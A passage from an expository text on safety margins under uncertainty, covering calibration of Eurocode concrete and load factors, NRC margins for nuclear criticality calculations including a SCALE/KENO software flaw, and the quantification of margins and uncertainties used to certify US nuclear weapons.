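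The finding that 1.5 is too low also has limits. Most of the specimens were less than 500 millimetres wide and deep, whereas concrete slab bridges are up to about 800 millimetres deep. Slobbe and colleagues believe the tests underrepresent large, lightly reinforced members, and they make their conclusion conditional on the tests being representative. The optimal factor of 1.53 also depends on what the analyst includes. It falls to 1.42 if the error in the calculated load effect is left out, and rises to 1.59 if only traffic loads are considered. Slobbe and colleagues call all calibration studies, including their own, "somewhat arbitrary" until engineers agree on which distributions to use.

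### Lost origins and hidden safety

Slobbe and colleagues could not explain the gap between 1.5 and 1.80 because they had too little information about how the formula was developed. Committees set most of the Eurocodes' partial factors for concrete by expert judgement and comparison with earlier rules, and the background documents are missing or hard to obtain. A document review and interviews with experts produced contradictory accounts of which uncertainties the concrete factor covers.

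Committees also wanted to use the same factor of 1.5 for most kinds of concrete failure. They therefore adjusted constants in the less accurate formulas, including the shear formula, to raise their reliability to a similar level. As a result, part of the margin is in a constant that looks like a property of concrete, and an engineer who later refits it to new tests could remove that part of the margin without realising it.

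The history of some older factors is better known, though they were hardly chosen more scientifically. Teichgräber (2024) recounts in *On the edge of structural code development* that Britain used a factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel in the early 20th century. In 1939, because the war had made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution reduced it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

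Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, use "hidden safety" for the reserve that comes from conservative choices inside simple models. This reserve causes no problems as long as everyone uses the simple model. If a designer switches to a more accurate model but keeps the old safety factor, the reduced uncertainty in the prediction lowers the probability of failure, but the loss of the conservative bias raises it.

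Teichgräber's thesis estimates both effects for wind loads. The better method uses wind records from the building site and wind-tunnel tests on a scale model. With this method, the required strength averages 62 percent of the Eurocode value, but the calculated probability of failure is 4.2 times as high. An additional factor of 1.20 on the wind load restores the original level of safety.

The result differs greatly between the parts of the wind model. Better data on wind speed reduce the required strength by 20 percent and raise the failure probability by only 8 percent, because the effects of losing the bias and reducing the uncertainty nearly cancel out. A better estimate of the effect of terrain and height reduces the required strength by 16 percent but triples the failure probability. The wind speed result is fairly well supported, since records from 265 German weather stations gave pressures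 averaging 82 percent of the Eurocode's. For terrain and height, Teichgräber found no data to check the assumed bias, so the tripling depends on an older expert estimate.

A safety factor calibrated with one model doesn't automatically suit a better one. The old factor can be too small because the new model lacks the old model's conservative errors, though the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

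### What the second-generation Eurocodes changed

According to Slobbe and colleagues, the revision of Eurocode 2 replaces the fitted shear formula with one that has a clear physical basis. The draft also gives detailed guidance on adjusting the partial factors for materials. The size of a factor depends on the bias and scatter that remain in tests, so better physics doesn't by itself justify a smaller one. A thesis by Qianhui Yu at EPFL in Lausanne covers related questions from the drafting work, such as how to calibrate partial factors when several types of failure are possible.

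For the Eurocodes as a whole, Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability of 810 design cases under the new generation's three rules for combining loads, from which each country must choose one. The weighted average reliability indices are 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target of 3.8. Under the rule with the highest average, individual cases that satisfy the same code range from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about 8 failures in 1,000 to 3 in a million.

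Much of this spread comes from using one load factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture, although some of these loads are much less predictable than others. In a trial calibration, Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ and obtained 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture, with a lower factor for permanent loads. The standard deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24, but using separate factors makes the code slightly more complicated.

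Countries have used the existing Eurocodes with these combination rules for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no reports of higher failure rates as a result. This is weak evidence that the margins are large enough, because the difference would be hard to detect among collapses from other causes. An index of 3.48 means about 25 failures in 100,000 structures over 50 years, compared with 7 at the target. As *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out, most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know the structures' real reserves of strength.

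### Dangers without a meaningful probability

Some engineers have wanted to give up safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that no single value of the factor has engineering significance, because strength divided by load is a random quantity. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the factor.

Doorn and Hansson object that in most applications nobody can calculate an objective probability of failure. The calculation needs a probability distribution for every danger, and some dangers have no meaningful one. Leaving those dangers out makes the calculated probability too low, while guessing their distributions makes it look more objective than it is. A safety factor leaves a margin for such dangers without an estimate of how likely they are. Doorn and Hansson still find probabilities useful for setting priorities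 and judging how much a safety measure helps.

Slobbe and colleagues concede that data alone cannot settle the distributions, because the probabilities in question are so small, and write that engineers should set them by agreement. A target reliability index of 3.8 is then partly a convention for comparing designs, and not a prediction that 7 slabs in 100,000 will collapse.

Reliability engineers reply that a probability need not be a frequency. Vrouwenvelder accepts that data are too scarce for a frequency interpretation and treats probability as a degree of belief. This lets an engineer combine natural variation and lack of knowledge in one calculation, and revise the result when new information arrives. For instance, if an inspector measures a crack in a steel structure, the calculated reliability may rise at first because the uncertainty is smaller, and later fall below the original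 estimate because the crack was worse than expected. Engineers use the calculated probability to help decide what to build, inspect or repair, and these decisions require some judgement of likelihood even when the data are poor.

The reply is convincing for model error in shear, where the judgement draws on 744 tests. It is much less convincing for mistakes and for hazards nobody has thought of, and Vrouwenvelder doesn't claim otherwise. In current practice, quality assurance deals with human error largely separately from the reliability calculation. As the European codes came in, Thorburn and MacArthur warned that too much attention to partial factors disguises the greatest risk to the public, which is gross error in design or construction.

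Doorn and Hansson's position also has a difficulty, which is how to choose the size of the factor. If a danger has no meaningful probability, there is no obvious reason to prefer a factor of 1.5 to one of 1.8. Clausen and Cantwell partly answer this by treating safety factor rules as methods for reaching decisions with incomplete data, not as criteria for whether a decision is right.

A calibrated margin can still give some protection against a danger that the calibration left out, but the stated reliability no longer applies. Suppose a mistake in the workshop makes every steel bar with an index of 4 weaker by 20 kN. The average strength falls to 80 kN, and the index to (80 − 50)/12.5 = 2.4. More than 99 percent of the bars still hold, but the failure probability rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 8 in 1,000, which is some 260 times as high.

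For hazards that engineers have overlooked, Vrouwenvelder recommends robustness, which means designing a structure so that local damage from any cause doesn't grow into total collapse. For example, hanging the machine from two separate bars, each strong enough to hold it alone, protects it if someone accidentally cuts through one, whereas a larger safety factor on a single bar would not.

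## Nuclear criticality and a margin for unknown errors in the code

Factories that make nuclear fuel have to store and process uranium without accidentally starting a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually releases two or three more neutrons. Each may split another nucleus, escape from the material, or be absorbed by a nucleus that doesn't split. If enough of them cause further splits, the reaction sustains itself and gives off radiation that can kill people nearby.

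The effective multiplication factor, keff, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At a keff of 0.95, a thousand neutrons fall to about six after 100 generations. At 1.05, they grow to more than 130,000. At exactly 1, the reaction is steady, or "critical", so 1 is the failure threshold. This threshold is physical, so engineers don't have to agree on a definition of failure, as they do for a steel bar that has stretched but not broken.

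US regulations require fuel factories to keep every process subcritical, with an approved margin, in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal ones, such as a burst water pipe above a storage rack. Flooding a real rack as a test would be too dangerous, so analysts calculate keff with computer programs, or "codes". Two common ones are KENO, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes in a package called SCALE, and MCNP, from Los Alamos. They follow large numbers of simulated neutrons through a model of the uranium, its containers and their surroundings. At each collision, tables of nuclear data give the chance that the neutron bounces off the nucleus, is captured by it or splits it. The calculated keff can be wrong because of errors in these tables, approximations in the model or programming mistakes.

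### Experiments with a known answer

Criticality analysts have better evidence about their codes than designers of nuclear weapons, who can no longer run full-scale tests. Laboratories have carried out thousands of "critical experiments", in which they adjust the amount of fuel, the water level or the spacing until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The true keff is then about 1, so an analyst who models the same experiment and gets 0.995 knows that the code's result is about 0.005 too low.

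*Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (Clarity, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One example uses 52 experiments with solutions of highly enriched uranium. The ratio of calculated to measured keff ranges from 0.990 to 1.024 and has an average of 0.9967, weighted toward the more precise experiments, so the bias is −0.0033. A negative bias is dangerous because the code makes the uranium look further from critical than it is.

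The bias is an average, and the code may do worse on the next system. Clarity and colleagues combine the scatter of the results with the experimental uncertainty to get a standard deviation of 0.0055. They multiply this by 2.055 to get a "bias uncertainty" of 0.0114. The multiplier gives 95 percent confidence that, for at least 95 percent of similar systems, the code understates keff by no more than the sum of the bias and the bias uncertainty. The B-basis strength of aircraft metals is the same kind of limit. The multiplier falls as the number of experiments grows, from 2.911 for 10 experiments to 1.807 for 275.

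This calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which the 52 results don't have. Clarity and colleagues accept it anyway, because the outliers are cases where the code overstated keff. In another of their examples, with uranium-233, the code understated keff in the outliers, so they rank the results and take one near the bottom as the limit. The lowest result gives 95 percent confidence if there are at least 59 experiments, since the chance that 59 random draws all miss the worst 5 percent is 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8 percent. With only 30 experiments the confidence drops to 78.5 percent, and the custom is to subtract another 0.02 to compensate. Clarity and colleagues found no documented basis for that number, but they believe it is conservative because it is large compared with the biases of modern codes.

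All these methods treat the experiments as independent, although the 52 come from only seven series. Experiments in a series often share the same fuel and equipment, so an error in describing the fuel would affect all of them. Clarity and colleagues call ignoring this nonconservative, but analysts have no standard way to correct for it. The effect on the limit is probably modest, because even if the 52 experiments were equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the bias uncertainty would rise from 0.011 to 0.016.

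### Working out a limit

Suppose that an analyst finds a bias of −0.005 and a bias uncertainty of 0.010, and that the regulator wants a further margin of 0.05. The highest keff that the analyst may calculate is

1 + bias − bias uncertainty − margin = 1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.05 = 0.935.

A storage rack with a calculated keff of 0.93 passes if that figure already includes twice the statistical uncertainty of the simulation. At 0.94, the company would have to make a change, such as moving the containers further apart. If the bias were +0.005, the code would be overestimating keff, and the limit could in principle rise. Clarity and colleagues report that the NRC has generally not accepted raising the limit for this reason, so the analyst would set the bias to zero and use a limit of 0.940.

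The first two deductions resemble the treatment of model error as a random variable in concrete design. The 0.05 deduction has no counterpart in concrete design and is more than three times as large as the other two combined.

With a margin of 0.05, the limit for the uranium solutions is also about 0.935. A solution at that limit would be critical in reality only if the code understated keff by 0.065, which is 11 standard deviations worse than its average error in the experiments. Ordinary scatter would almost never produce such an error. The margin protects against errors that the experiments didn't reveal, such as a programming mistake in a feature that none of them used.

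### Why the margin should not fall below 0.02

The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) includes ISG-10, guidance for staff who review this extra margin at fuel factories. The margin is officially called the "minimum margin of subcriticality", though the industry also calls it the "administrative margin" or "arbitrary margin". The NRC defines it as an allowance for errors in calculating keff that are unknown or hard to identify or quantify.

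A larger margin means fewer containers in a room or smaller batches, and companies had been asking for smaller margins. Faster computers had also let them replace cautious models with realistic ones. The NRC was concerned about the two changes together, because each removed some of the reserve. Teichgräber's more accurate wind model also removed some of the reserve in buildings.

The NRC had generally accepted a margin of 0.05 for factories that handle low-enriched uranium, without detailed justification. ISG-10 keeps that practice for ordinary processes with adequate validation and allows smaller margins if the company can justify them. It sets a floor of 0.02 for two reasons. First, physicists generally know the nuclear data only to within 1 or 2 percent. This doesn't translate directly into an error of 0.02 in keff, but analysts have often seen biases and scatter of a few percent. Second,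 code users have found programming errors that changed keff by 1 to 2 percent.

The weakness of this argument from experience is that the errors found so far don't show how large the remaining ones are. The NRC concedes that it can't entirely rule out larger errors. It expects analysts to reduce the risk by modelling the experiments with the same code options they use for the factory.

Some companies had tried to justify their margin statistically. They calculated the limit once with the chosen margin and once with a stricter statistical method that didn't include it. If the first limit was lower, they concluded that the margin was large enough. The NRC rejects this as a justification. Both methods use the same experiments, so the comparison can only show that the margin covers the statistical uncertainties in one of the methods. Neither method would account for an error that affects none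 of the experiments.

### An error that went unnoticed for seven years

Kiedrowski (2014), in *Methodology for Sensitivity and Uncertainty-Based Criticality Safety Validation*, proposes setting the margin's allowance for software errors equal to the "detection limit", the largest error that users and developers could have overlooked. MCNP's developers judged that somebody would already have noticed an error larger than 0.005, because the code dates from before the 1970s and has more than 10,000 users, and the best experiments are accurate to 0.001 or 0.002. For newer or less popular codes, Kiedrowski suggests 0.01 to 0.03. These allowances cover only software errors, and the analyst adds others for nuclear data and for the particular process.

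Kiedrowski thought a margin of 0.005 would probably suit KENO and SCALE too. At the time, SCALE contained a three-year-old flaw that could make its calculated keff too low by several percent.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *SCALE User Notice* (2018) explains how the flaw worked. Analysts sometimes model one piece of a large system and put imaginary mirrors at its edges. A neutron that reaches a mirror bounces back, as if an identical piece stood on the other side. KENO V.a, one version of KENO, supports mirrors only on the faces of a box, but a 2011 release of SCALE partly disabled the check that enforced this rule. If a user put mirrors on both ends of an upright cylinder, the program ran without a warning but ignored them, so neutrons that should have bounced back escaped. The flaw was discovered after a user wrote to the help desk. Until Oak Ridge restored the check, users could get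 the right answer by enclosing the cylinder in an empty box.

An error of several percent exceeds the NRC's minimum margin of 0.02 and could use up the usual margin of 0.05. In Kiedrowski's defence, the error affected only users who had broken a rule in the manual, and the codes may well be accurate to 0.005 in the ways thousands of people use them. But the detection limit then applies only to those uses, not the whole program. A validation study would probably have missed this flaw, because real experiments have edges and analysts can usually model them without mirror boundaries.

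The NRC had already warned of another possible error in KENO V.a in 2005, and NRC (1991) warned of errors in a set of nuclear data that came with KENO and SCALE. This record supports having a margin for unknown errors, but it gives less support to any particular size of margin.

### What justifies a smaller margin

The more closely the experiments resemble the factory process, the more likely the code is to make the same errors on both, and the less margin the analyst needs for unknown errors. In the NRC's example of finished fuel assemblies, a company could justify a small margin with experiments on assemblies in water that have nearly the same pellets, metal cladding, spacing and enrichment. It should leave other kinds of experiments out of that validation, because they could hide the code's bias for these assemblies.

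Analysts can also measure similarity with a number, *c*ₖ. They calculate how strongly each system's keff responds to every item of nuclear data, then weight each response by the uncertainty of that item. If the lists *S*₁ and *S*₂ hold the responses of the two systems, and the table *C* holds the uncertainties and their correlations, then

*c*ₖ = *S*₁*CS*₂ᵀ / √(*S*₁*CS*₁ᵀ × *S*₂*CS*₂ᵀ).

In a simplified case, only two items matter, with independent uncertainties of 1 and 2 percent. Raising the first item by 1 percent raises keff by 0.4 percent in both the experiment and the factory process. Raising the second by 1 percent raises keff by 0.1 percent in the experiment and 0.3 percent in the process. Multiplying each response by the item's uncertainty gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the experiment, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the process. The resulting *c*ₖ is 0.28/(0.447 × 0.721), or 0.87. The NRC regards 0.95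 as a sign of very high similarity and gives no credit for such similarity below 0.90, so this experiment wouldn't help to justify a smaller margin.

The method assumes that most of the bias comes from uncertain nuclear data. According to Kiedrowski, experts generally accept this, though nobody can show it rigorously. The result also depends on uncertainty estimates, which change. For spent reactor fuel, Clarity and colleagues report that a few experiments with mixed uranium and plutonium fuel once passed a relevance threshold of 0.8. After an update to the uncertainty data, none of them passed, although some again appear relevant with a later set of data.

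Companies can also rely on cautious modelling. An analyst might assume the most dangerous concentration of uranium in a tank, or leave out steel that would absorb neutrons. The NRC says such assumptions generally raise the calculated keff by at least several percent, and it lets companies count the excess towards the total margin. If a model dependably overstates keff by 0.03, a margin of 0.02 gives the same protection as a margin of 0.05 with an exact model. The company must show that the overstatement exceeds ordinary variation in the process, and must commit to the same modelling practices for the life of the factory. This makes explicit the kind of reserve that writers of concrete codes often left hidden in their formulas.

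No formula combines these considerations into a margin. The NRC tells its reviewers to use their best judgement, and admits that they generally can't quantify the chance that a process is critical when the code calculates that it is subcritical. Two competent reviewers could therefore approve different margins for the same factory. ISG-10 notes that the NRC had approved significantly different values for different factories.

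### Where the experiments run out

Laboratories now carry out few critical experiments, so analysts often use old ones done for other purposes. These seldom match the system being analyzed perfectly, so analysts have to decide how far they can extend the validation domain. Clarity and colleagues cite guidance that limits extrapolation to 10 percent beyond the range of the experiments, and gaps between experiments to 20 percent of that range.

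Their uranium-233 example shows how the limit changes. The bias depends on the typical energy of the neutrons that cause fission, so they fit a trend line to 180 experiments with energies up to 10.1 electronvolts (eV). The last column of the table includes an added margin of 0.05.

| Neutron energy | Bias | Bias uncertainty | Highest allowed keff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 eV | 0 (trend positive) | 0.016 | 0.934 |
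| 1 eV | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.926 |
| 50 eV (extrapolated) | −0.027 | 0.020 | 0.904 |

The uncertainty grows at 50 eV because the trend line is less certain far from the data. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the nuclear data might be less accurate at energies the experiments didn't cover. A company with such a process would need new experiments or another allowance.

A system can also lie outside the validation domain when its energy is within the tested range. The National Research Council's softball example had a similar problem. Clarity and colleagues combine experiments on uranium solutions, where the neutrons are slow, with experiments on uranium metal, where they are fast. They then use the trend line to predict the bias for a solution in heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The neutron energy in this solution falls between those of the two groups.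 The trend line gives a bias of −0.002, but the true bias is −0.013. This error of about 0.01 is small compared with a margin of 0.05, but could use up half of a margin of 0.02.

Combining the groups also distorts the average bias, which is −0.0038 for the solutions, +0.0012 for the metal, and −0.0013 for all of them together. A factory that used the combined figure would underestimate the code's error for its solutions by almost two thirds.

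Some materials in a factory or a spent-fuel store may be missing from the relevant experiments. Adding a few experiments that contain the material to a large set doesn't solve the problem, because they barely change the average. If the material absorbs neutrons, the analyst can remove it from the model and accept a higher keff. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate how wrong the nuclear data for the material might be. For panels containing boron-10, a strong absorber, the uncertainty in the data is at most 2 percent. Clarity and colleagues suggest changing the boron content in the model by 10 percent and subtracting the resulting change in keff from the limit. They describe this factor of five as purely arbitrary but easy to defend.

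They list the deduction separately from the margin for unknown errors, which sensibly keeps the whole 0.05 available for a flaw like the one in KENO. They also warn that extra margin can't make up for a poorly described system or an inaccurate calculation. NASA rejected "analysis-only" factors for a similar reason.

### Far from critical, close to danger

A process with a low keff can still be unsafe. In an example from the NRC, a vessel of dry uranium dioxide powder may have a keff far below 1, but adding water could be enough to make the powder critical. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Conversely, natural uranium in ordinary water may have a keff close to 1 but can never exceed it, because too few of the nuclei are uranium-235 and the water absorbs too many neutrons.

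The NRC therefore distinguishes the "margin of subcriticality", the distance to the threshold in keff, from the "margin of safety", the distance in a physical quantity such as the amount of water. The relation between them depends on the system. Suppose each litre of water that leaks in raises keff by 0.01 in one vessel and 0.05 in another. A margin of 0.05 in keff then allows for five litres in the first vessel but only one in the second.

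The NRC intends the margin for unknown errors to cover only uncertainty in the calculation, not leaks. Companies handle process changes by setting operating limits on quantities such as mass and moisture. If keff is very sensitive to those quantities, errors in the model's description of the process will also have a larger effect, so a company may need a larger margin in keff as well as tighter operating limits.

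Analysts can bring the two margins closer together by calculating keff for the flooded vessel instead of the dry one. The limit of 0.935 then applies to the worst condition the company considers credible, and safety depends on whether the company chose that condition well. Some factories have a higher keff limit for abnormal conditions than for normal ones. The NRC allows this if the abnormal conditions are unlikely and workers would quickly notice and correct them.

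The rules also don't require the company to show that a condition is subcritical if reaching it takes two or more unlikely events. Suppose that water can reach the powder only if a pipe bursts and someone has also left the vessel open. The company may then calculate keff with only one of these failures, which leaves the powder dry and keff far below the limit. The pipe and the lid protect against a chain reaction in this case, and lowering the keff limit from 0.935 to 0.90 would add no protection.

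## Nuclear weapons and the ratio of margin to uncertainty

The United States stopped full-scale nuclear tests in 1992. The directors of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, must still tell the Secretary of Energy every year whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing to keep them so. Meanwhile the weapons' materials age, and each replacement part takes a weapon a little further from the tested design.

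The country had carried out nearly 1,200 nuclear tests by then, but few of them examined the same function in the same type of weapon, and most recorded only overall results such as the energy released. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a review by the government's scientific advisory group JASON, conclude that the data are too limited for confident statistics and would remain so even if testing resumed. The National Academies, which evaluated the laboratories' method for Congress in 2009, add that the old tests rarely took place near a failure threshold. The laboratories therefore rely heavily on simulation.

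In late 2025, President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion over whether the order meant explosive tests. The budget request for fiscal 2027 has no line for nuclear weapons tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

### Margin, uncertainty and their ratio

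In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, presents it as a common framework for Livermore and Los Alamos, where they were senior managers.

Analysts first list the points at which a weapon could fail, which they call "performance gates". Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine. A spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Above that minimum, the spark's strength barely affects how much energy the fuel releases, but below it the fuel doesn't burn. The usual formulas for small errors become unreliable near such a "cliff", so analysts measure how far the system is from it.

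Each gate has a performance threshold, the lowest value at which the system works. Analysts make a best estimate of the value the system will reach at the low end of its operating range. The margin *M* is this best estimate minus the threshold. The uncertainty *U* combines how far the true value might fall below its estimate with how far the true threshold might lie above its estimate. The laboratories then divide *M* by *U*.

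Suppose a component needs an estimated signal of 100 units, but the true threshold could be 5 units higher. A simulation predicts a signal of 130 units, but the true signal could be 10 units lower. The margin *M* is then 30, the uncertainty *U* is 15, and the ratio is 2. In the worst case, the signal is 120 and the threshold is 105, which leaves 15 units. This remainder is *M* − *U*, which is positive whenever the ratio is above 1.

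Now suppose that the simulation leaves out a physical process that could reduce the signal by another 10 units. *U* should have been 25, which gives a ratio of 1.2 and leaves the signal only 5 units above the requirement in the worst case. If the missing process could reduce the signal by 20 units, *U* should have been 35 and the ratio 0.86. The signal could then fall to 100, below the 105 that the component needs. Analysts who don't know about the process will report a ratio of 2 in both cases.

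The result also depends on how analysts combine the errors. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013), a guide for new analysts at Livermore, uses the square root of the sum of the squares, as concrete engineers do for independent errors. For errors of 10 and 5 units, this gives a *U* of 11.2 and a ratio of 2.7. Including the missing error of 10 raises *U* to 15 and lowers the ratio to 2, which is the ratio that simple addition gave without that error. The square-root method would make *U* too low if the errors came from the same faulty piece of physics.

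Eardley and colleagues use another convention, subtracting *U* from the margin before dividing. This gives the original example a margin of 15 and a ratio of 1. The same component can therefore have a ratio of 1, 2 or 2.7 depending on the convention, and a reader who doesn't know which was used can't tell whether a higher number means a safer component.

### What the 2009 evaluation found

Congress asked for the evaluation partly because the laboratories hoped to use QMU to certify a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, without testing it. The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, carried out the study. The evaluation's main chapter, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, calls the method "sound and valuable" and recommends that the laboratories use it more widely. The committee found that QMU had led the laboratories to quantify uncertainties as well as margins, and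 had helped them direct research money to the uncertainties that mattered most.

The committee considered the ratio most effective for tracking changes in a weapon over time, for instance to decide when to replace an ageing part. The laboratories still use QMU in this way. JASON (2026) reports that the laboratories are on track to update every weapon system's margins and uncertainties as a function of the age of its plutonium core by fiscal 2030.

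Comparisons between laboratories were less reliable. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* lists the definitions the laboratories used in the 2007 assessment. Sandia and Livermore set *U* at one standard deviation, and Los Alamos set it at two. If one standard deviation in the signal example is 15 units, Livermore would report a ratio of 2 and Los Alamos a ratio of 1 from the same evidence. Livermore and Los Alamos also defined an important threshold differently, with Los Alamos requiring more than 80 percent of total yield and Livermore more than 90 percent. The committee called such inconsistencies unnecessary and confusing.

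The committee was less concerned about differences in how the laboratories estimated *U*. Los Alamos mainly varied the inputs to a simulation of one weapon. Livermore tried to build a single model that would explain tests of several designs, which also gives some evidence about errors in the model. The committee thought this variety could lead to better methods, but it had seen no organised attempt to find out which worked best.

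Its most serious concerns were about the simulations themselves, which left out some physical phenomena, including some that scientists had recognised as potentially important, and modelled others only crudely. Computers were too slow to solve the best available equations accurately, and the laboratories did not estimate the resulting numerical errors. For four poorly understood parts of the physics, the laboratories used adjustable parameters, which they called "knobs" and set to match old tests and related experiments.

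Adjusting a physical parameter to match test data can hide a numerical error in a simulation. If the error makes a result too low, an analyst may raise the parameter until the result matches an old test. The simulation then fits that test because the adjustment offsets the error, and the same adjustment may not suit a weapon whose materials have aged. The committee warned that the laboratories could attribute a discrepancy to one kind of error when another had caused it.

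Running the code thousands of times with different inputs doesn't solve this problem. It measures how the code responds to those inputs, on the assumption that the real weapon responds the same way. A process missing from the code has no input to vary, so it adds nothing to the calculated *U*.

The committee nevertheless concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if its design was close enough to tested ones. It asked them to look for ways to quantify "closeness". Criticality analysts use *c*ₖ for this, but it covers only uncertainties in nuclear data. Before the evaluation was complete, Congress refused to fund the new warhead for fiscal 2008.

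### Keeping variation and ignorance apart

The uncertainty *U* can mix variation between individual weapons with ignorance about something they all share. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a paper written for Sandia, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) call the variation "aleatory" and the ignorance "epistemic", and insist that analysts quantify them separately.

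The National Academies use two imaginary stockpiles to show why it matters whether uncertainty comes from differences between weapons or from incomplete knowledge about all of them. In the first, manufacturing varies so much that 10 percent of the weapons fail. In the second, the weapons are practically identical, and there is a 90 percent chance that all of them work and a 10 percent chance that none do. Using two weapons instead of one raises the chance of at least one success to 99 percent in the first stockpile, but leaves it at 90 percent in the second.

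Saying that a device has a 95 percent probability of working is therefore ambiguous. In another Sandia report, *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties*, Diegert, Klenke and colleagues (2007) recommend using "frequency" for the share of devices that work and "belief" for confidence in a claim about all of them.

Most real cases involve both variation between weapons and error in the simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts an average signal of 130 units, with a standard deviation of 10 between weapons, but may be wrong by up to 15 units in either direction for all of them. A weapon fails if its signal is below exactly 100. If the simulation is 15 units too low, about 3 weapons in a million fail. If it is 15 units too high, the average signal is only 115 and about 7 in 100 fail. Adding 10 and 15 gives a *U* of 25 and a ratio of 1.2. A manager can't tell from that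 ratio how widely the possible failure rates differ, or whether to tighten manufacturing or improve the simulation.

Vrouwenvelder's approach to buildings combines variation and ignorance in a single degree of belief, which is adequate for many decisions about one structure. But a stockpile contains many copies of the same design, and one shared error could disable all of them, so the Sandia position that the two should be kept separate seems right there. Separating them is sometimes difficult in practice because, as Pilch and colleagues point out, engineers who have too few measurements to describe a variation statistically must treat it as ignorance.

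The laboratories disagree partly because they do different work. Sandia is responsible for many non-nuclear components, and can often test enough of them to measure how much they vary. Los Alamos and Livermore assess the nuclear parts, where most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Diegert and colleagues therefore wanted more experience before adopting the single ratio that the other two laboratories favoured.

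### Why a ratio above 1 is not a probability

If *U* is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the ratio is the same as the reliability index used for buildings, and analysts can convert it into a failure probability. They can't use that conversion if *U* means anything else. The table shows what a ratio of 2 would imply if *U* described only one kind of uncertainty.

| Meaning of *U* | What *M*/*U* = 2 implies |
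|---|---|
| A limit that the total error never exceeds | No weapon fails |
| Standard deviation of normal variation between weapons | About 2.3 percent of weapons fail |
| Standard deviation of a normally distributed error shared by all weapons | A 2.3 percent chance that all fail |
| Standard deviation of variation with an unknown distribution | Up to 20 percent of weapons fail |
| Half-width of a Lorentzian curve, which has very long tails | About 15 percent of weapons fail |

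Diegert and colleagues make the same point with a ratio of 1. If *U* is the standard deviation of normal variation, 84 percent of weapons work. If *U* is a firm limit on ignorance, any ratio above 1 means that reliability is essentially "ONE". They add that the laboratories treat this second reading as a certification statement, not a measured reliability. Raboin similarly explains that the laboratories assert the reported reliability of 1.0 for the nuclear parts because there were never enough tests to measure it, even before testing stopped.

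A threshold of 1 for the ratio of margin (*M*) to uncertainty (*U*) is adequate only if *U* is a true limit. The National Academies give three reasons to doubt that it is. The true distribution may have long tails, analysts may be unable to show that their limits cover all of it, and their estimate of *U* is itself uncertain. The laboratories accepted the last point and wanted ratios well above 1. Raboin's rule of thumb is that a ratio above 3 gives high confidence, while one below 2 calls for more detailed work on both *M* and *U*.

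A higher threshold for the ratio helps if analysts have underestimated *U* somewhat. If *M* is 30 and *U* is 10, the ratio is 3, and the true uncertainty could be almost three times the estimate without using up the margin. But analysts can't know how likely this protection is to be enough without evidence about how far estimates of *U* tend to be wrong.

### Failure modes missing from the list

Analysts calculate each ratio for a single failure mode. Raboin calls an unrecognised failure mode the most serious kind of unknown, because the analysis may then address the wrong problem. A separate allowance for unknown errors, like the one used in criticality safety, would help little here because nobody knows which quantity needs the extra margin.

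The National Academies warn that blind use of QMU could hide such a failure. Engineers might change a part to increase the margin on yield, which would improve the reported ratio, but unintentionally weaken the protection against an accidental nuclear explosion.

Pilch and colleagues recommend widening the ranges of inputs beyond what the evidence justifies, to search for unexpected cliffs. They also want to keep safety factors and redundant systems, because a quantified *U* is not a strict substitute for them. However, they oppose hiding conservative assumptions inside the analysis. They would instead report a best estimate and its uncertainty separately, so that decision makers can see how much caution the result contains.

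Sandia's older designs combined conservative requirements, scenarios and assessments. Their margins were so large that tests of stored weapons almost never found a failure caused by too little margin. Most of the failures they did find came from defects in production and assembly. According to Diegert and colleagues, the focus on these defects contributed to engineers losing track of how large the original margins were. Writers of concrete codes had a similar difficulty with hidden safety. A margin of unknown size may still protect a weapon, but engineers can't tell how much of it ageing has used up.

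Eardley and colleagues suggest checking the experts' record. They estimate from informal conversations at the laboratories that about 24 of the nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, confounded the people who planned them. They propose that an independent historian make a proper count. The rate may be too high for today's weapons, because engineers have analysed them more carefully than earlier ones and because some of the tests deliberately explored uncertain designs. But the earlier experts could test a design again after a surprise. The 2 percent can't simply go into *U*, because it measures how often experts were wrong and not by how much.

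## Reactor protection software and doubt about the safety argument

Engineers who assess the software that shuts down nuclear reactors express safety as a failure probability, so they can combine it with the probability that their own reasoning is mistaken. This was harder for nuclear weapons experts, who could not simply add their chance of being wrong to the uncertainty *U*. For reactor software, the combined probability is often much higher than the failure probability the engineers first calculated.

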